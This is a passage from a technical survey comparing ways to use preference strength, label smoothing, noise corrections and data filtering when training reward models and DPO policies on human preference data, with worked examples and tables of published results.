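Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary, margin and weighted losses on 70-billion-parameter reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench was 91.5% with both the ordinary and margin losses, and 92.7% with the weighted loss. When they started from a model already trained to predict separate helpfulness scores, accuracy was 92.7% with the ordinary loss, 93.0% with the margin loss and 93.7% with the weighted loss. The weighted loss led by 1.2 points in the first comparison and 0.7 in the second, but the team used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to report, so leads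 this small are weak evidence.

The advantage almost disappeared when the same three losses were built into DPO. On Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 judges responses to difficult prompts, the three policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with an uncertainty of nearly three points either way.

Wang and colleagues argue that a margin penalizes correct predictions too heavily. If raters call A much better and the model gives a gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. They suggest that the high loss could drive the model away from a correct prediction. This can't happen for a single pair, because the loss still falls as the gap widens in A's favor. It is more plausible across a dataset, where widening gaps that already have the right sign could worsen other predictions. They also argue that weights reduce the influence of labeling errors, which are more common among slight preferences.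 That seems right on average, but a mistaken "much better" then has three times the effect.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* offers the broadest comparison. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, using margins, weights, soft labels and three versions of ordinal regression. The best version was the symmetric one, in which preferences for A and B share the same thresholds. This makes sense, since which response gets the name A is arbitrary. These are the average RewardBench scores:

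| Training data and base model | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Learned symmetric thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 84.3% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 76.4% |

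Learned thresholds had the highest score in three of the six rows. Their average across all six was 78.5%, compared with 76.8% for weights, 75.4% for margins and 73.8% for soft labels. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, they scored highest in four of six cases.

The order of the other three treatments is much less stable. For Llama, margins beat weights and weights beat soft labels on HelpSteer2, but the order reversed on HelpSteer3. Scores on safety questions differed most. With Llama and HelpSteer2, they ranged from 68.9% for soft labels to 89.7% for learned thresholds. On HelpSteer3, however, soft labels had the highest safety score. A developer who tests only one dataset and one base model could therefore choose the wrong treatment.

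Afsharrad and colleagues used the same random seed for every run, so we don't know how much of this variation is chance. In another experiment, they moved varying shares of the HelpSteer2 grades one level up or down at random and retrained the Llama model with learned thresholds. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3% with no grades moved, 80.8% with three quarters moved, and 84.6% with all moved. Corrupting more labels should not improve a model, so differences of three or four points between single runs may be due to chance.

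They interpret this result as robustness to raters who misjudge how strong a preference is. It also suggests that exact grades contribute little to ranking accuracy, since the model did just as well when every grade was moved by one level. Such a move changes the recorded strength of a preference but almost never reverses its direction.

The training setup may also have favored the thresholds. The models trained for eight passes over the data, and the final version was chosen by accuracy on validation pairs. Wang and colleagues had found that more than one pass made ordinary reward models overfit HelpSteer2. Margins and weights keep pushing reward gaps wider, so long training probably harms them more. Learned thresholds also require the developer to set a penalty on large thresholds. Without it, if the model can sort every training pair into the right grade, scaling up all rewards and thresholds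 together keeps lowering the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues chose the size of the penalty separately for different models and datasets.

### Can a reward model predict strength?

The model with learned thresholds predicted the exact grade, out of seven, for 29.7% of 448 HelpSteer2 pairs it had not seen, and came within one grade for 72.5%. On HelpSteer3 validation data, the figures were about 55% and 85%.

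For comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to the rewards of HelpSteer2 models already trained with the other three losses. The best of these predicted the exact grade 16.1% of the time and came within one grade 48.7% of the time. They conclude that a model has to learn the thresholds during training.

The three fitted models were easy to beat. About 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs have an averaged grade of 0, and another 33% have a slight preference. If the test pairs are typical, always answering "tie" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55% of the time, which is better than any of the three models. The learned thresholds also beat always answering "tie", but by much less than they beat the models.

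Afsharrad and colleagues also measured the gap in reward when a model ranks a pair wrongly. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, by an average of 3.83, while the model with learned thresholds ranked 282 wrongly, by an average of 0.50. Making fewer errors is a real improvement for this pair of runs, but the smaller average gap is harder to interpret because the penalty on thresholds also keeps all rewards small. Dividing the ordinary model's rewards by 7.6 would shrink its average gap to 0.50 without changing any rankings. A fair comparison would measure each model's gaps on wrongly ranked pairs relative to its typical gap on correctly ranked ones.

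### Margins that no rater chose

Grading takes raters' time, so several teams use models to calculate margins instead. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts the margin according to the reward model's confidence. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) estimates strength of preference from the scores of several reward models. On pairs with strong preferences, where the responses already differed a lot, its margins alone brought only minor gains, but combining them with soft labels worked well.

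Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, recalculate margins while the policy trains. They start from DPO-style losses with a fixed margin, compute the current gap between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, and assign larger margins to pairs with larger gaps. A penalty keeps the margins from moving too far from a uniform value. They report an average improvement of 4.4% on benchmarks with AI judges. With a Mistral model, for example, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 20.7% with a fixed margin to 22.9%. They made the preference pairs by scoring five responses to each prompt with a reward model and keeping the best and worst.

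Such a margin measures how far the model already agrees with a label, not how strongly a rater felt. In the five-rater example, once the model leans toward A, the three votes for A get larger margins and the vote for B, a −3, gets a smaller one. This is useful if the −3 was a mistake, but if it came from the only rater who noticed a false statement, the method weakens the most valuable judgment in the set.

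*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) grades individual responses instead of comparisons. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, and training raises the chance that the chosen response's rating exceeds the rejected one's. The distribution can have two peaks, so it can represent disagreement about the same response. Labels of good, normal or bad can tie the scale to absolute quality, which helps distinguish two terrible responses from two excellent ones. Adding these labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on model size.

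### Whether intensity should count

A strong preference can express certainty or importance. A rater may be certain that correcting a typo improves a response but consider the improvement trivial. The same rater may be unsure which of two investment plans is safer but think the choice matters a great deal. Llama 2's lowest grade combined "negligibly better" and "unsure", so ratings at that grade can't be used to distinguish small differences from uncertain judgments.

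If strength of preference means certainty, how to use it is mostly an empirical question. A developer can show raters the same pairs again and check whether they reverse slight preferences more often than strong ones. Soft labels suit this interpretation because the developer can use the repeat data to set their values.

If strength means importance, even a developer who knew exactly how much each rater cared would have to decide whether those who care more should have more influence. The case for this is clear when the −3 is about a dangerous dose and the three +1s are about a friendlier tone. It is weaker when the −3 comes from someone who hates emojis. Most elections count every vote equally, however strongly people feel, and a developer who treats raters as a representative body may want to do the same.

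Developers who want raters to apply the developers' standards can avoid much of the problem by defining each grade. For example, they might reserve "much better" for cases where the other response contains a serious error. A large weight then reflects the developer's view of which faults matter most, rather than how strongly a rater feels about style.

### Whether one rater's "significantly" equals another's

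Adding up strengths from different people also assumes that they use the scale in the same way. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on direction and strength together in the raw HelpSteer2 judgments and found a κ of 0.49, which is only moderate. This figure doesn't show whether raters had different preferences or just used the scale's words differently.

Suppose the fifth rater gives every pair a 3 in one direction or the other, while the other raters nearly always give 1s. The weighted loss then gives the fifth rater three times the influence of each other rater on nearly every pair, just because of how that rater uses the scale. A developer could divide each rater's scores by that rater's average strength. The −3 would then have a weight of 1, and the gap for the example would return to 1.10. If the fifth rater normally gives 1s too, the −3 would keep nearly all its weight.

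This correction relies on the value judgment that everyone cares equally on average, so a rater who really does care more about most pairs loses that extra influence. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation can show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Even if his claim is too strong, no one can tell from the ratings alone whether a rater feels strongly or just uses strong words. Having all raters grade a few of the same pairs helps, especially when the difference is factual, such as one wrong date. Their grades show whether they use the words alike for that kind of fault, but show less about how much they care.

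Ordinal regression has the same problem, because a single set of thresholds assumes that "much better" starts at the same reward gap for every rater. With enough labels per rater, a developer could learn separate thresholds for each person, but that would treat every difference in how raters use the scale as a difference in what they mean by the words.

Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest defining the grades in the raters' instructions. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population would prefer that response, and the developer could use 0.75 directly as the soft label. The method assumes that raters' labels are correct on average, even if individual raters are far off. They compare this to a weight-guessing competition in which 787 guesses about an ox averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound less than its actual weight. In their experiments, finer scales produced more accurate reward models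 than a choice between two options.

A shared definition would make the grades easier to compare, but raters would be reporting what they expect other people to prefer instead of what they prefer themselves. A rater who noticed a dangerous error in A but expected most people to miss it would have to report that A is slightly better.

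## Label smoothing and corrections for suspected errors

Raters sometimes misread a prompt or click the wrong button. A developer who doesn't know which pairs were mislabeled as a result can adjust every label by the same amount. The size of the adjustment depends on an assumed error rate, e. Two common methods use the same e but move the target in opposite directions.

### Two adjustments from one error rate

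Label smoothing replaces a hard label of 1 with 1 − e and a hard label of 0 with e. With e at 0.1, a judgment that A is better becomes a target of 0.9. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of DPO, proposed this version of DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. For a label that favors A, the loss is

loss = −(1 − e) ln σ(d) − e ln σ(−d)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, tried to undo the errors instead. Their method, robust DPO, assumes that each true label flips with probability e before it reaches the dataset. It subtracts the expected effect of the flips:

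loss = [−(1 − e) ln σ(d) + e ln σ(−d)] / (1 − 2e)

If labels actually flip at that rate, this loss equals, on average, the ordinary loss on the true labels. Both formulas also work for reward models.

The number that multiplies −ln σ(d) acts as the target. Under smoothing with e at 0.1, it is 0.9 for a label favoring A and 0.1 for a label favoring B. Under the correction, it is 1.125 and −0.125. If a share p of the labels favors A, the averages are

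smoothed target = e + (1 − 2e)p

corrected target = (p − e) / (1 − 2e)

In the five-rater example, dropping the tie leaves three votes for A and one for B:

| Treatment, with e at 0.1 | Target | Best gap |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Smoothing | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Correction | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| Majority vote, then smoothing | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Majority vote, then correction | 1.125 | No finite value |

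With β at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A against B by about 59,000 with no adjustment, 4,800 after smoothing, and 2.3 million after the correction.

The correction undoes the assumed label errors, while smoothing applies them a second time. Suppose 81.25% of true preferences favor A and 10% of labels flip. The recorded share favoring A is then 75%. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) also derive this shift for DPO in *ROPO*. The correction recovers the 81.25%. Smoothing applies another 10% of flips to the recorded share and gives 70%, which is further from the true share.

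Smoothing is easier to defend as an allowance for small samples. With four raters and e at 0.1, it gives the same target as adding half an imaginary vote to each side, which turns a 3–1 split into 3.5 votes out of 5, or 0.70. Counting the fifth rater's tie as half a win for each response gives the same result. By this reasoning, e should shrink as votes accumulate. With 40 raters, half a vote per side is equivalent to an e of only 0.012.

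The methods differ even more on the many datasets that have one label per pair. Under the ordinary loss, a label's pull on the gap fades toward zero as the gap widens in its favor. With e at 0.1, the pull under smoothing reaches zero at a gap of 2.20 and then reverses. Under the correction with the same e, the pull never drops below 0.125, so only other pairs or the end of training can stop the gap from growing. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their loss also pushes harder in the wrong direction when a label is wrong, and they rely on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones.

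A gentler alternative puts the flips inside the logarithm:

loss = −ln [(1 − e) σ(d) + e σ(−d)]

For any share between e and 1 − e, this gives the same best gap as the correction, but it gives little weight to labels that the model confidently contradicts. If the gap is −5 and a label favors A, the label's pull is 0.05, compared with 0.99 under the ordinary loss and 1.12 under the correction.

The names of these methods don't reliably show which one a study used. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, list robust DPO among label-smoothing techniques. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, cite a paper on controlling response length as the source of their "rDPO" baseline, which leaves unclear which loss they ran. It is safer to check the formula. The method is smoothing if the formula adds e times the loss for the reversed label, even if the study calls it robust DPO, and the correction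 if it subtracts that term.

### When errors are not random

Both methods assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong, regardless of the topic or the rater. Liang and colleagues call this the standard assumption for learning from noisy data. It fits misclicks, but not most disagreement among raters about style, safety or values.

Suppose raters agree unanimously on three quarters of the pairs and split 60 to 40 on the rest, which all concern one topic. Dissenting labels make up 10% of the data, so a developer sets e to 0.1. On the disputed topic, smoothing lowers the target only from 0.60 to 0.58, and the correction raises it only to 0.625. Both methods change the targets for the unanimous pairs more.

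Estimating e separately for each topic can make matters worse. If the developer treats all dissent on the disputed topic as error, e becomes 0.4 and the corrected target is (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.2 = 1, which no longer reflects the minority's judgments. Whenever less than half of the raters dissent, setting e equal to the observed share of dissent produces a target of 1, as a majority vote does.

Errors can also run mostly in one direction. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) allows for this by giving each pair two flip rates, one for each direction. If the −3 in the five-rater example came from the only rater who noticed a false statement in A, the three votes for A are wrong. The standard correction would then move the target further from the truth, because it assumes that each label is more likely right than wrong.

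Comparisons between similar responses violate the assumption less severely. Zhu and colleagues describe errors that become more likely as two responses get closer in quality. In their formula, the chance of a correct label is σ(αd), where d is the true gap in quality and α sets how reliable raters are. A model trained on such labels learns gaps of αd instead of d. Since every gap shrinks by the same proportion, the developer can compensate by changing β and doesn't need e.

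Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested a uniform correction in simulations, generating preferences from a known formula and flipping 10% to 40% of the labels. When the flips were random, the correction cut the average relative error in the estimated preferences from 0.63 to 0.41, and the version with flips inside the logarithm cut it to 0.39. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, ordinary training learned the wrong direction, meaning the wrong relative importance of the features. The correction made the estimated preferences stronger but left the angle of error in their direction unchanged at 0.59.

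### A fixed error rate or the actual votes

A developer with several raters per pair doesn't have to assume the same uncertainty for every pair. Smoothing the majority label to 0.9 gives the same target whether five raters were unanimous or split three to two. Using the vote shares as targets would instead give 1 for the unanimous pair and 0.6 for the split one.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tested a different use of soft labels. If p is the soft label for a pair, the loss is

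loss = −ln σ((2p − 1)d)

A label of 0.5 has no effect. A label of 0.75 pulls toward A at half strength, but the gap keeps widening instead of settling at 1.10. The method therefore uses the share to set the strength of the pull and doesn't train the model to reproduce that share.

The study compared this loss with ordinary DPO and with conservative DPO, using each pair's soft label instead of a fixed e. The label probabilities came from a large language model, PaLM 2-L, rather than from human votes, and the same model later judged the results. On a dataset of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a film, policies trained with ordinary DPO beat PaLM 2-L's plans in 83.2% of comparisons, compared with 76.0% for conservative DPO and 85.5% for the new loss. Against plans written by GPT-4, the figures were 66.2%, 35.7% and 72.4%. Differences on summarization and dialogue were much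 smaller.

Conservative DPO was nevertheless the best of the three at predicting which response the labeling model preferred. The study attributes this to a difference between matching preference probabilities and writing good text. A policy that keeps modest odds between two responses may still have a poor response as its most likely output, and the tests always used the most likely output. This explanation seems plausible, but part of the difference may also come from the settings, since a smaller β would have let conservative DPO move further from the reference model. The result suggests that a target that describes raters accurately may not produce the best-liked policy.

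### Tests with deliberately flipped labels

Three groups have directly compared ordinary DPO, smoothing and the correction. Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of film reviews, used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and flipped 40% of the training labels. They also trained on Anthropic's human-labeled dialogue data without adding flips. Luo and colleagues flipped labels in about 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and trained a small Qwen model three times at each flip rate. Zhu and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions and responses.

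| Test | Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Smoothing | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, average reward | 40% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Dialogue with Llama 2, improvement in win rate over the starting model | None added | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |
| UltraFeedback, win rate against DPO on clean labels | 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| UltraFeedback, win rate against DPO on clean labels | 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |
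| AlpacaFarm with Llama 2, win rate | 30% | 56.8% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| AlpacaFarm with Qwen3, win rate | 30% | 46.3% | 46.9% | 50.4% |

The correction did best in every row. Smoothing did worse than ordinary DPO in four rows and better in the two from Zhu and colleagues, so its effect seems to depend on the setup. Smoothing also helped when Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the film-review test with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. The average reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the correction.

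In five of the six rows, however, the researchers had created exactly the kind of error the correction assumes. Luo and colleagues also gave both methods the true flip rate, which no developer has. Even with that advantage, the correction recovered only about a third of the performance DPO lost at a flip rate of 30%.

The dialogue row is the only test on unaltered human labels. Chowdhury and colleagues tried values of e from 0.1 to 0.4 for the correction, found that 0.1 worked best, and used the same value for smoothing. Since 0.1 was the lowest value they tried, a lower one might have worked better. A higher win rate is also weak evidence that 10% of the labels were wrong, because the correction widens reward gaps whether or not the labels contain errors.

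### Looking for the errors one pair at a time

Newer methods estimate which labels are wrong. *PLC-DPO*, from August 2026, treats each label as possibly clean, reversed or uninformative. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, it compares each pair's current reward gap with the recent average gap. A gap that strongly favors the chosen response is evidence for a clean label. One that strongly favors the rejected response suggests a reversed label, and one near the average suggests a pair with no clear winner. The method converts this evidence into weights for combining three losses, which are the ordinary loss, the loss for the opposite label, and a loss that discourages any large gap.

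Cho and colleagues tested the method on 57 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark. With a reward model as the judge, it beat ordinary DPO in 60.5% of comparisons on average. When they flipped 5% to 30% of the labels at random, the method still won 62% to 71% of comparisons against DPO trained on clean labels, on a set of 80 prompts. They also replaced up to 30% of the pairs with pairs of equally scored responses, and the method's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points.

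Those flips and ties were all artificial. To check the method against human disagreement, Cho and colleagues applied a trained model to MultiPref. The average weight on "uninformative" was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for pairs with some dissent and 0.100 for pairs where "tie" was the most common answer. The weight rose with disagreement, as it should, and the differences were statistically clear, but they were small, and the weight was low even in the last group.

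It is also doubtful that *PLC-DPO* works by finding the reversed labels. Luo and colleagues reran it on their UltraFeedback data and confirmed that it performs well, with an average win rate of 54.0% against DPO on clean labels. But the share of its correction that fell on flipped labels matched the flip rate at 10%, 20% and 30%, as it would if corrections were spread at random. The method also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, so at least part of its benefit must come from something else.

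Their own method, *RW-DPO*, gives each label a reliability between 0 and 1, which stays at 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. Its average win rate was almost the same, at 54.1%. Between 26% and 51% of its correction fell on flipped labels. It flagged fewer than a third of the flipped labels, and at least half of the labels it flagged were correct. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) similarly estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. It ignores a label when that probability is one half and can reverse the label when the probability is higher.

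Having only one judgment per pair limits how well any such method can work. Luo and colleagues show that even if a developer knew the true gap d, and a flipped label was as likely as an unflipped one beforehand, the best possible guess about whether the label had been flipped would be wrong with probability σ(−|d|). At a gap of 1.10 that is 25%, because someone who mildly prefers A will sincerely choose B a quarter of the time. A surprising label on a close pair looks the same whether the rater made a mistake or sincerely preferred the other response that day. A developer could reduce this uncertainty by collecting more judgments of the pair, but not by using a more elaborate loss.

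These methods also share a weakness with Dawid and Skene's. Once the model has learned the majority's preferences, labels from a minority that consistently disagrees look as if they were reversed by mistake.

### How to choose the error rate

Many developers use no adjustment. The 2025 versions of TRL, a popular training library from Hugging Face, set e to 0 by default. Its "label_smoothing" option sets e for both smoothing and robust DPO, so the two are easy to confuse.

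*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that values of e from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. Liang and colleagues cite studies that estimate the noise in preference data at 20–40%. These estimates are poor settings for e if they count disagreement as noise, because at an e of 0.4 the correction turns any 60% majority into a unanimous one. Chowdhury and colleagues also show that the correction needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data as training on clean labels, which is 1.6 times as much at an e of 0.1 and 25 times as much at 0.4.

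Overestimating e can also increase error. When Luo and colleagues left all labels clean in their simulations, the relative error was 0.16 with ordinary DPO and 0.45 with the correction, which was still set to account for some flipped labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing e by cross-validation, which means training a model with each of several values and keeping the value whose model best predicts held-out labels. This is reasonable if the labeling errors are random, since they then lower every model's score similarly. But if raters consistently favor confident falsehoods, a model that also favors them will score higher on the held-out labels.

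Repeated judgments give more direct evidence of e. If every changed answer were a slip, the 68% agreement in the small repeat study described earlier would imply an e of 0.2, with a plausible range of about 0.12 to 0.31. This overestimates e if some raters had only a weak preference and sincerely changed their minds, so it is better to estimate e from repeated judgments of pairs with a clear answer.

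An audit can also reveal consistent misreadings of the instructions, which repeats do not. The developer draws a random sample of labels and has a qualified person check each one against a written definition of an error. If 20 of 200 labels are wrong, e is about 0.10, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.14. For the three-to-one vote, that range gives a corrected gap between 1.29 and 1.71. The audit should cover each major topic and group of raters, since a large difference in their error rates would rule out using a single e.

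The estimate also has to describe the labels that enter training. Majority voting removes most slips. If five raters each slip 10% of the time, smoothing their majority labels with an e of 0.1 allows for more than ten times as many errors as those labels contain.

### Calling people's answers mistakes

An audit can count errors only after someone has decided what an error is. That is easy for a wrong dose or a misclick. For preferences about tone or politics, setting the assumed error rate e above zero amounts to claiming that some share of people either misreported their preferences or were wrong to hold them.

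In the three-to-one vote, the correction lowers B's share from 25% to 19%, which removes a quarter of the dissent. It doesn't identify any particular vote as mistaken, so no rater can object. In Coyne's terms, a developer can reasonably do this if its raters extend the company's own judgment, but a developer that has promised raters authority needs evidence that they would take back the discounted votes.

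Smoothing overrides raters even when they agree, although it may seem more neutral because it favors neither side of a dispute. If all five raters reject a response that explains how to poison someone, smoothing with an e of 0.1 trains the model as though one person in ten would choose it.

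## Removing disputed items and unreliable raters

Filters act only on particular pairs, raters or judgments, usually by removing them before training, whereas smoothing and corrections adjust every label by the same rule. Some filters drop pairs on which raters disagree or only slightly prefer one response. Others exclude raters who fail attention checks or who disagree too often with other raters or with the designers. A third kind uses a reward model or a language-model judge to drop, flip or down-weight labels that conflict with its output.

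In the five-rater example, nearly all of these filters reduce the influence of the −3 or remove it. In the gaps below, the 0 counts as half a win for each response, and the last three rows assume a reward model that already scores A 1.10 above B.

| Filter | What remains | Best gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | All five scores | 0.85 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | Nothing | No target |
| Keep the three closest scores | +1, +1, +1 | No finite value |
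| Exclude the fifth rater as unreliable | +1, +1, +1, 0 | 1.95 |
| Drop labels the model contradicts | +1, +1, +1, 0 | 1.95 |
| Down-weight such labels to e^(−1.10), or 0.33 | All five, with a third of a vote for the −3 | 1.44 |
| Flip such labels | Four votes for A and the 0 | 2.20 |

### What a unanimity filter does to a mixed dataset

Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are factual and half are value-laden. On each factual pair, 95% of raters favor the same response; on each value-laden pair, 60% do. Three raters judge each pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree.

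| | Factual pairs | Value-laden pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters with the majority view | 95% | 60% |
| Chance that three raters are unanimous | 0.95³ + 0.05³ = 86% | 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28% |
| Share of the dataset before filtering | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the dataset after filtering | 75% | 25% |
| Remaining labels that favor the majority view | More than 99.9% | 77% |

On the factual pairs, the filter removes nearly all the wrong labels while discarding only a seventh of the data. On the value-laden pairs, it discards 72% of the data and raises the majority's apparent share from 60% to 77%, because three raters are more likely to all come from the larger group (probability 0.216) than from the smaller one (0.064).

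Keeping only the pairs on which all n raters agree raises the odds in favor of the majority view to the power n, which multiplies the best-fitting reward gap by n. With three raters, the gap here triples from 0.41 to 1.22. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy would then multiply the odds of the majority's response by about 190,000 instead of 58. Taking a majority vote of three raters distorts the data less, turning a 60% majority into 65%. A unanimity filter distorts the data more as raters are added. With five, value-laden pairs shrink to 10% of the data and the majority appears to be 88%.

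### How Nvidia filtered the HelpSteer datasets

Nvidia's rules come close to requiring unanimity, though they look milder. For HelpSteer2-Preference, as described earlier, Wang and colleagues kept the three closest scores for each pair and dropped the pair if those scores spanned more than two points or their average rounded to 0. Scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3 fail because the closest three (−1, 2 and 3) span four points, and scores of −1, −1 and 1 fail because their average rounds to 0.

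Raters could not enter a 0, so two scores on opposite sides are at least two points apart, and only −1 and +1 are exactly two apart. Three scores that mix −1 and +1 average a third of a point from zero, which rounds to 0. Every pair that reached reward-model training therefore had three retained scores on the same side. The spread rule removed 10% of the pairs and the rounding rule removed 22% of the rest, or about 30% in total. When five people rated a pair, two could disagree with the other three and the retained scores could still all be on the same side, because the rule discards the outlying scores first.

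These steps raised agreement between raters from a κ of 0.49 to 0.84 and then 0.88. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of reliable data, but removing disagreement necessarily raises agreement. If three raters labeled every pair by flipping coins, they would be unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs, and keeping only those pairs would make agreement perfect.

HelpSteer3 uses the same rules. Wang and colleagues explain that a wide spread in scores suggests either an "overly subjective" task or raters who missed something important. Only the second is an error. Raters also wrote a sentence or two justifying each choice, which could have helped tell these cases apart, but the rule uses only the scores.

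The earlier dataset of separate ratings on a five-point scale used filters for both items and raters. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), three people rated each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The vendor checked each rating at least twice and removed the work of raters it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. The team then dropped the 10% of samples whose ratings still varied widely. Together, these steps removed about half of all ratings.

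Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 before that last step. Part of the improvement came from clarifying the guidelines, for example on how to rate helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. Clearer guidelines can remove misunderstandings without discarding anyone's opinion, so it makes sense to try them before filtering.

### Selecting the raters

A developer can also screen people before they rate anything. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes a training course for raters that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. HelpSteer3 required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for other languages. These requirements concern knowledge, so raters can still disagree about style or values, although people with such qualifications may share some tastes.

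Attention checks test whether raters are making an effort, using items with an obvious answer, such as a pair of identical responses or a pair in which one response is plainly gibberish. A single check is weak evidence, since someone clicking at random between two options passes half the time. With ten checks and one failure allowed, a random clicker passes about 1% of the time, and a careful rater who slips on 2% of items passes 98% of the time. A good check has an answer that people would give whatever their taste or political views.

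Testing raters by their agreement with the designers' own labels is much less neutral. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that the team labeled a set of texts for sensitive content and ranked several model responses, then compared candidates' answers with its own. It also had candidates write responses to sensitive prompts. The project used about 40 contractors. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, reports that about three quarters of them were under 35 and 90% had a university degree, and that OpenAI gave no comparable information for GPT-4. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that even after the screening, labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

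Such a screen can give the same score to a careless candidate and to a careful one whose tastes differ from the designers'. In a made-up test, half the items are factual, half concern taste, and the pass mark is 75%. The careful candidate matches the designers on 95% of the factual items and 40% of the taste items, for a total of 67.5%. The careless candidate, who shares the designers' tastes, matches them on 70% and 65%, for the same total, so both fail. Scoring the two halves separately would show which candidate is careless, though rejecting both may be right if raters are there to apply the designers' judgment.

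### Using reward models to find bad labels

An influential early method of checking labels by model appeared in January 2024, in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. It has four steps:

1. Train ten reward models on the same preference pairs, presented in a different order each time.
2. For each pair, calculate the reward gap between the chosen and the rejected response under each model, and take the average. The study calls this average the preference strength.
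3. Sort the pairs by strength. A negative average means that the models favor the response the rater rejected, and an average near zero means that they see little difference.
4. Flip the labels of the lowest pairs, smooth the labels of ambiguous ones, or give each pair a margin based on its strength.

On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, about 25% of pairs had a negative average gap, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one such pair, which was almost certainly mislabeled, the prompt was "How do you study for a test efficiently?" and the rater had chosen the reply "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap for that pair was −5.86.

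The researchers then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on validation pairs, but flipping the labels in those tenths made the data useful. Models trained on the next two tenths performed close to chance. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest validation pairs, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 weakest.

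GPT-4 compared the policies trained with the treated reward models against a policy trained with the ordinary one. On harmlessness, the policies from the treated models won 22% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the treatment, and lost 6% to 10%. The results on helpfulness were much closer, and they won 20% to 28% and lost 16% to 21%. All these policies were trained without a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which probably makes flaws in a reward model more harmful than usual.

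The report's summary adds that flipping and smoothing work if a developer can accurately identify the noisy labels. Agreement among the ten models can't establish that the labels were identified accurately, because the models are not independent. They all learned from the same raters and differ only in the order of their training data.

### Comparing thirteen cleaning methods

PrefCleanBench, introduced in Yeh and Li's *Clean First, Align Later* (September 2025), is the broadest comparison of automatic filters. It tests 13 methods on four datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, UltraFeedback, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and HelpSteer2. Two methods had GPT-4o score both responses, then removed or flipped labels that disagreed with its scores. Two used reward models trained on the dataset, much as the 2024 study did. Four used six public reward models and removed or flipped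 a label when the rejected response scored higher on either all six or a majority, depending on the method. The other five used rules of thumb, such as keeping the most complex prompts.

For the main results, Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset. A separate reward model then scored the trained model's responses, with these averages for some of the methods:

| Cleaning method | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
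|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Whole committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
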